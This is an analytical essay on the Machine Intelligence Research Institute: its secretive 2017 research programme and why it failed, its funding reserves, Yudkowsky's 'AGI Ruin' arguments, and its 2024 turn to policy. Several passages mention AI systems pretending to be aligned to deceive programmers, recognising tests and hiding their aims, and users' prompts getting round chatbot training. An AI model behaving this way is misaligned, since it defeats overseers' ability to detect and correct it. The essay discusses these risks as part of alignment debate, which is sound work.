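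Pace's point that few outsiders had offered useful criticism before 2017 is a fair answer for the older mathematics, but it is less convincing for the new programme. MIRI staffed that work partly with software engineers, so many more outsiders should have been able to at least find faults in the code and the frameworks behind it.

Secrecy had benefits too, although they are just as hard to measure. One reader commenting on *On MIRI's new research directions*, a post linking to the 2018 announcement, found the closed policy "quite sensible" because it helped researchers focus. MIRI mainly intended the policy to avoid speeding up dangerous AI. If the programme produced nothing powerful, there was less to protect than MIRI had feared. But ideas that fail to make AI safe could still help someone build it, so the failure does not show that publishing would have been harmless.

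MIRI had also expected secrecy to make recruitment harder. It still doubled its research team in two years, though the policy may have put some people off. Engineers who left after the programme ended probably had little public work to show for their time there.

Donors had less information, as MIRI had predicted, but this did not leave MIRI short of money. Larks divided each charity's cash and pledged funding by its planned spending for the following year to estimate how long it could last.

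| Larks's review | Cash and pledges | Planned spending for the next year | Years of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $9.35 million | $6.8 million | 1.4 |
| 2020 | $13.38 million | $6.5 million | 2.1 |
| 2021 | about $30 million | about $6 million | 5.2 |

MIRI's reserves more than doubled in the year after it announced the failure. Larks attributed this to large cryptocurrency donations. Gifts like these depend heavily on a few people's wealth and loyalty, so they are not a sign that donors in general approved of the research or the secrecy. But MIRI could evidently keep its main funders without showing them results, so it was under less financial pressure to explain what had gone wrong.

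The clearest harm from the secrecy came after MIRI's largest research effort failed, because outsiders learned almost nothing from the negative result. If the research had succeeded, MIRI could have published it later, and outsiders would only have had to wait. When an open project fails, other researchers can study what it tried and avoid repeating its mistakes. Larks made a similar point in 2019 about Ought, another AI safety organisation, whose early experiments seemed to have gone worse than it had hoped. He thought donors should not hold this against Ought, because negative results are valuable.

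Later accounts explain little more. MIRI's summary for LessWrong, *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, repeats Soares's verdict without adding any technical detail. MIRI later commented that it had gone "all-in" on the programme, and that the ideas might still hold a "tiny scrap of hope". No one who worked on the programme until the end seems to have published a detailed account. MIRI may still be right to keep dangerous details private, but it is hard to see why it could not have said in general terms which assumptions had failed.

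## How did MIRI get from the 2020 update to its 2024 pivot?

For the next two years MIRI had no main research project. It looked for better plans, talked to other people working on the dangers of AI, and continued to support agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. It also helped set up a shared workspace for other groups, including the alignment organisation Redwood Research, and often suggested that engineers apply to Redwood. Annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, according to MIRI's funding update from the end of 2024.

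### Explaining the pessimism

One of MIRI's experiments was the Visible Thoughts Project of late 2021. MIRI offered to pay for long interactive stories in which the writers recorded the thinking behind each step. It wanted to use them to train language models whose reasoning people could read. The project was also a way to find recruits. MIRI wanted to pursue a handful of Yudkowsky's ideas but needed people who could lead a project without his constant help.

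In November 2021 MIRI began publishing long discussions between Yudkowsky and other alignment researchers. In them, Yudkowsky explained why MIRI's leaders thought so little of other people's proposals, which Bourgon had left out of the 2020 update. He thought almost everyone avoided the hard problems and chose projects they knew would succeed and lead to a publishable paper. He respected Paul Christiano for at least trying to have foundational ideas, though he thought those ideas were all wrong. He expected Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, to get "far too little done far too late".

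When asked what researchers should do, Yudkowsky first answered "I don't know". He had a few ideas for machine-learning experiments. Even after the failure of the secret 2017 programme, he wanted to run them as a large private project staffed by people he trusted, but he didn't know how to set one up.

Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, linked this writing to the failure of the research programme in comments he posted in 2022. He said Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer concentrating on alignment research, so they had more time to explain their views. They were also less sure what work would help, and hoped franker discussion would lead more people to think clearly about the problem. As Bensinger understood them, MIRI's research had produced results, but too slowly to matter before AGI arrived. He added that neither had checked his summary.

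### Yudkowsky's case for despair

On April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI. He wrote that MIRI had not solved the alignment problem and that humanity obviously wasn't going to. Many readers couldn't tell whether he meant it. Bensinger explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the post was sincere except for its joke title and a closing answer that pretended the whole post was a joke.

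Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of dying, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Going from a 1 per cent chance of survival to about 2 per cent therefore adds as much dignity as going from 50 per cent to 67 per cent. He wanted this measure to keep people working even if they expected to fail.

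He also warned researchers against basing their plans on hopeful assumptions because they think everyone is doomed otherwise. A plan that rests on three independent assumptions of this kind, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, has less than a 1 per cent chance of matching the real world. Bensinger said that in MIRI's view nearly everyone working full-time on alignment did something like this, for example by assuming that the first powerful AI systems would be safe by default.

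In June, Yudkowsky (2022) set out 43 numbered points in *AGI Ruin* about why he expected AGI to kill everyone. He thought alignment was possible, and wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he thought they had to succeed on the first try that mattered.

His central argument starts from the fact that developers can safely make mistakes only with systems too weak to kill everyone. But he thought a weak system could not stop other people from building a dangerous one, so somebody would eventually have to rely on a powerful system. Any good behaviour developers had trained into it under safe conditions would then have to carry over to very different and more dangerous conditions. Some problems might not appear until then. For instance, a system has to be fairly capable before it can deceive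 its programmers by pretending to be aligned.

None of these steps depends on the failure of the 2017 programme. Yudkowsky complained that nobody knew what was going on inside large neural networks. MIRI had hoped to avoid that problem by replacing gradient descent, and the programme's failure matters to the argument mainly because it removed that possible solution.

Not everyone at MIRI shared his despair. Five MIRI researchers had answered a survey that Bensinger ran in 2021. Asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, they answered 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

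These numbers are alarming, but three of the five gave about a 30 per cent chance of avoiding such an outcome, and the question included outcomes less bad than extinction. Five volunteers are too few to represent the whole team. Still, they answered only months after the 2020 update, so some people at MIRI evidently knew that its largest project had failed and were still much more hopeful than Yudkowsky.

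### The turn to policy

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reportedly gained 100 million users within two months (MIRI, *May 2024 newsletter*, 2024). Yudkowsky reached a much larger audience in March 2023, when he called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new AI training runs. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing, according to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter.

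In October 2023 MIRI announced that Bourgon would take over from Soares as chief executive and that Soares would become president. Soares wrote that this mostly made official what was already happening, since Bourgon had run the institute day to day for years. He also wrote that morale had been low and that he hadn't "seen many hopeful paths before us". Bourgon blamed this partly on the research failure, but thought it had also been hard on the staff to see both the chief executive and the founder despair so openly.

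In MIRI's January 2024 strategy post, Bourgon explained that MIRI would put policy and communications ahead of research. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments would not agree to that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

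Bourgon said MIRI changed its strategy partly because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had contributed to this by impressing some of its staff more than they expected. Those staff now thought it more plausible that developers could reach a dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

MIRI also had more hope in public opinion and governments, because policymakers and the public had responded more sensibly to warnings about extinction than its staff had expected. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had joined hundreds of scientists and other public figures in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon had attended a forum in the US Senate where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking attendees for their probability of doom. Bourgon still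 thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but he preferred it because every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse.

In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on how long it would take for AGI to arrive. The median answer was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6 years because one researcher answered 52.

One colleague dissented in a footnote to the announcement. They supported a short push on communications and policy but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. They wanted more staff for empirical work and more technical arguments aimed at regulators, government scientists and AI companies, because they doubted regulation would achieve much in the next one to three years. MIRI took up part of this idea by starting a technical governance team, which studies safety standards and answers governments' requests for comment.

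Yudkowsky and Soares had moved much further from MIRI's old plan. They now thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced.

### How much did the failure explain?

The failure of the 2017 programme clearly contributed to the pivot. Bourgon listed falling hope in technical solutions as one of his two reasons, and MIRI's leaders had lost the project they had the most hope in. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had worked hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50 per cent. He didn't explain why that chance later seemed to be almost nothing, but he said MIRI's attempt had been worth making because nobody could have known beforehand that the problems would be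 too hard. He seems to have taken the failure as evidence about how hard alignment is, though it could equally have come from bad execution or a flawed theory.

But the pessimism is older than the programme. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that Soares saw only a 5 per cent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful for a while after some important people in AI impressed him at a conference in Puerto Rico. He lowered his estimate again when the political situation got worse and he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that he stopped saving for retirement because he expects AI to kill everyone. He must have decided this around 2016, before the programme began.

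The timing also suggests that the research failure alone did not cause the pivot. All the futures Bourgon described in 2020 involved technical research, and MIRI then spent about two years looking for more of it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky dismissed the idea that people could just decide not to build AGI. He wrote that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time unless hardware and software progress both halted worldwide. A year later, after the public's reaction had changed but nothing about MIRI's research had, MIRI was asking governments for something close to that halt.

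MIRI was free to do something else because its research programme had failed, and it chose policy because public opinion had changed. If the programme had been going well in 2023, MIRI would probably have kept research as its priority even after ChatGPT. If the public had ignored Yudkowsky's warnings, MIRI would probably have kept looking for a technical plan. This explanation relies heavily on the reasons MIRI's own staff gave, but the order of events fits their account.

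### Were MIRI's leaders too pessimistic?

MIRI's failure to replace gradient descent is weak evidence about whether other people can align the systems that gradient descent produces. Paul Christiano, who replied to *AGI Ruin* the same month, accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought they could learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. He also thought that when one version of a technique failed, Yudkowsky was too quick to conclude that further research on it was hopeless.

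In March 2023, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent, challenged the thinking behind the 2017 programme more directly. He disputed the comparison between training and evolution, which Soares had illustrated with people's taste for ice cream. Pope argued that evolution shapes the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, but that evolution has very little direct influence on what the brain learns. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts what a network has learned.

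Pope thought the ice cream example was misleading for a related reason. Each person starts learning in the modern world, eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and wants more. Nobody today grew up among hunter-gatherers and then began behaving strangely in a supermarket. Pope concluded that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admitted this is not easy, but he thought it does not require new foundations for AI.

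Pope also doubted Yudkowsky's sense of which problems are hard. Yudkowsky had assumed that a well-known image-generation method took a lot of work to get running, but its inventor had it working in under 24 hours. He had also dismissed an argument that neural networks would become intelligent because they resemble the brain. These mistakes are a reason to trust his intuitions less, though a method that is easy to get working can still be hard to make safe.

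Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, answered a similar criticism in late 2025. He said that which kind of AI would become powerful had never been central to MIRI's case, and that networks that developers grow rather than design are even harder to align. His reply fits MIRI's reasons for starting the 2017 programme, but it doesn't address Pope's argument that gradient descent gives developers more control over an AI's values than evolution had over ours.

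The chatbots of the time were some evidence for Pope's view. He pointed out that OpenAI had aligned ChatGPT well enough that most ordinary conversations went as the company intended, although clever prompts could quickly get round its training. He added that these attacks came from users, and that the model was not trying to break its own rules.

However, success with a chatbot like this cannot show that the same methods would work on a system capable enough to recognise a test and hide its aims. Yudkowsky and Pope could both expect good results on weak systems, because they mainly disagree about whether those results carry over to much stronger ones.

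### What happened to the research

Another worry was that MIRI would discourage people who might have succeeded where it had failed. One reader of the 2024 announcement predicted that it would have little political influence but would succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". In 2022, another reader had told Bensinger that some people felt "hung out to dry" because Yudkowsky dismissed most approaches to alignment without saying what researchers should do instead.

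Bensinger had replied that trying to solve alignment directly was still the most useful thing the world could do, even if Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer the best people to do it. He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, so that much of the field could move to whichever worked best. MIRI also promised to help find funding for any idea that had even a slight hope of working and did not already have enough money.

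Bourgon wrote in January 2024 that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. But in the middle of the year, MIRI announced that it was parting with the whole Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. Senior staff had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both.

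Some readers found this hard to reconcile with MIRI's new aim. One argued that the point of a pause is to use the extra time, so MIRI should want the research to be ready. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work and expected to sponsor more. MIRI thought the team's research was worth having, the staff member said, but MIRI's leaders weren't hopeful enough about it to fund it. That may be a fair use of limited money, but it is odd for an organisation with about two years of reserves to drop slow theoretical research just as it starts campaigning for more time.

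Abram Demski, one of the researchers who lost their jobs, described the experience in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He was burned out on highly secretive work and thought that the lack of outside feedback slowed research significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI". He had never been clear what was supposed to happen if the researchers came up with something good enough. He worked mainly on agent foundations, so his remarks are only partly about the 2017 programme, but they are rare testimony from someone who did secret work at MIRI and later decided that the secrecy had hurt the work.

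Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat have since formed a new team with two other researchers at Resolution, an organisation that works on automating alignment research. Jeremy Gillen, a member of the team, writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they plan to continue the old work with help from AI. He agrees with MIRI that slowing or stopping the race to superintelligence generally matters more than technical safety work, and he expects most such work to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon. He still thinks it is worth building up the knowledge that alignment will need.

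### MIRI since the pivot

MIRI now works mainly through its communications and technical governance teams. MIRI (2024) confirmed in its May 2024 communications strategy that this work took priority over technical alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. The governance team has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and for 2026 it planned to turn its proposals into specific steps that legislators could take up.

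MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, close to what it had spent at the height of the 2017 programme. That December it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, partly to find out whether donors who had paid for research would also pay for advocacy. It still supported a small amount of its own alignment research.

MIRI's leaders have not become more hopeful. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025) gives its research scientists' view that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would lead to an unprecedented catastrophe. In October 2026, according to Gioino, Soares said that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

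MIRI has said little more about the 2017 programme. During the 2025 fundraiser, a sceptical donor asked which of MIRI's past projects had failed but were worth trying. Sabien, speaking for himself, named an ambitious research push involving many people, which he thought had been "absolutely the right bet" even though it produced essentially nothing. He dated it to 2020 and 2021, but he was almost certainly describing the last stage of the 2017 programme. He didn't say why it had failed.
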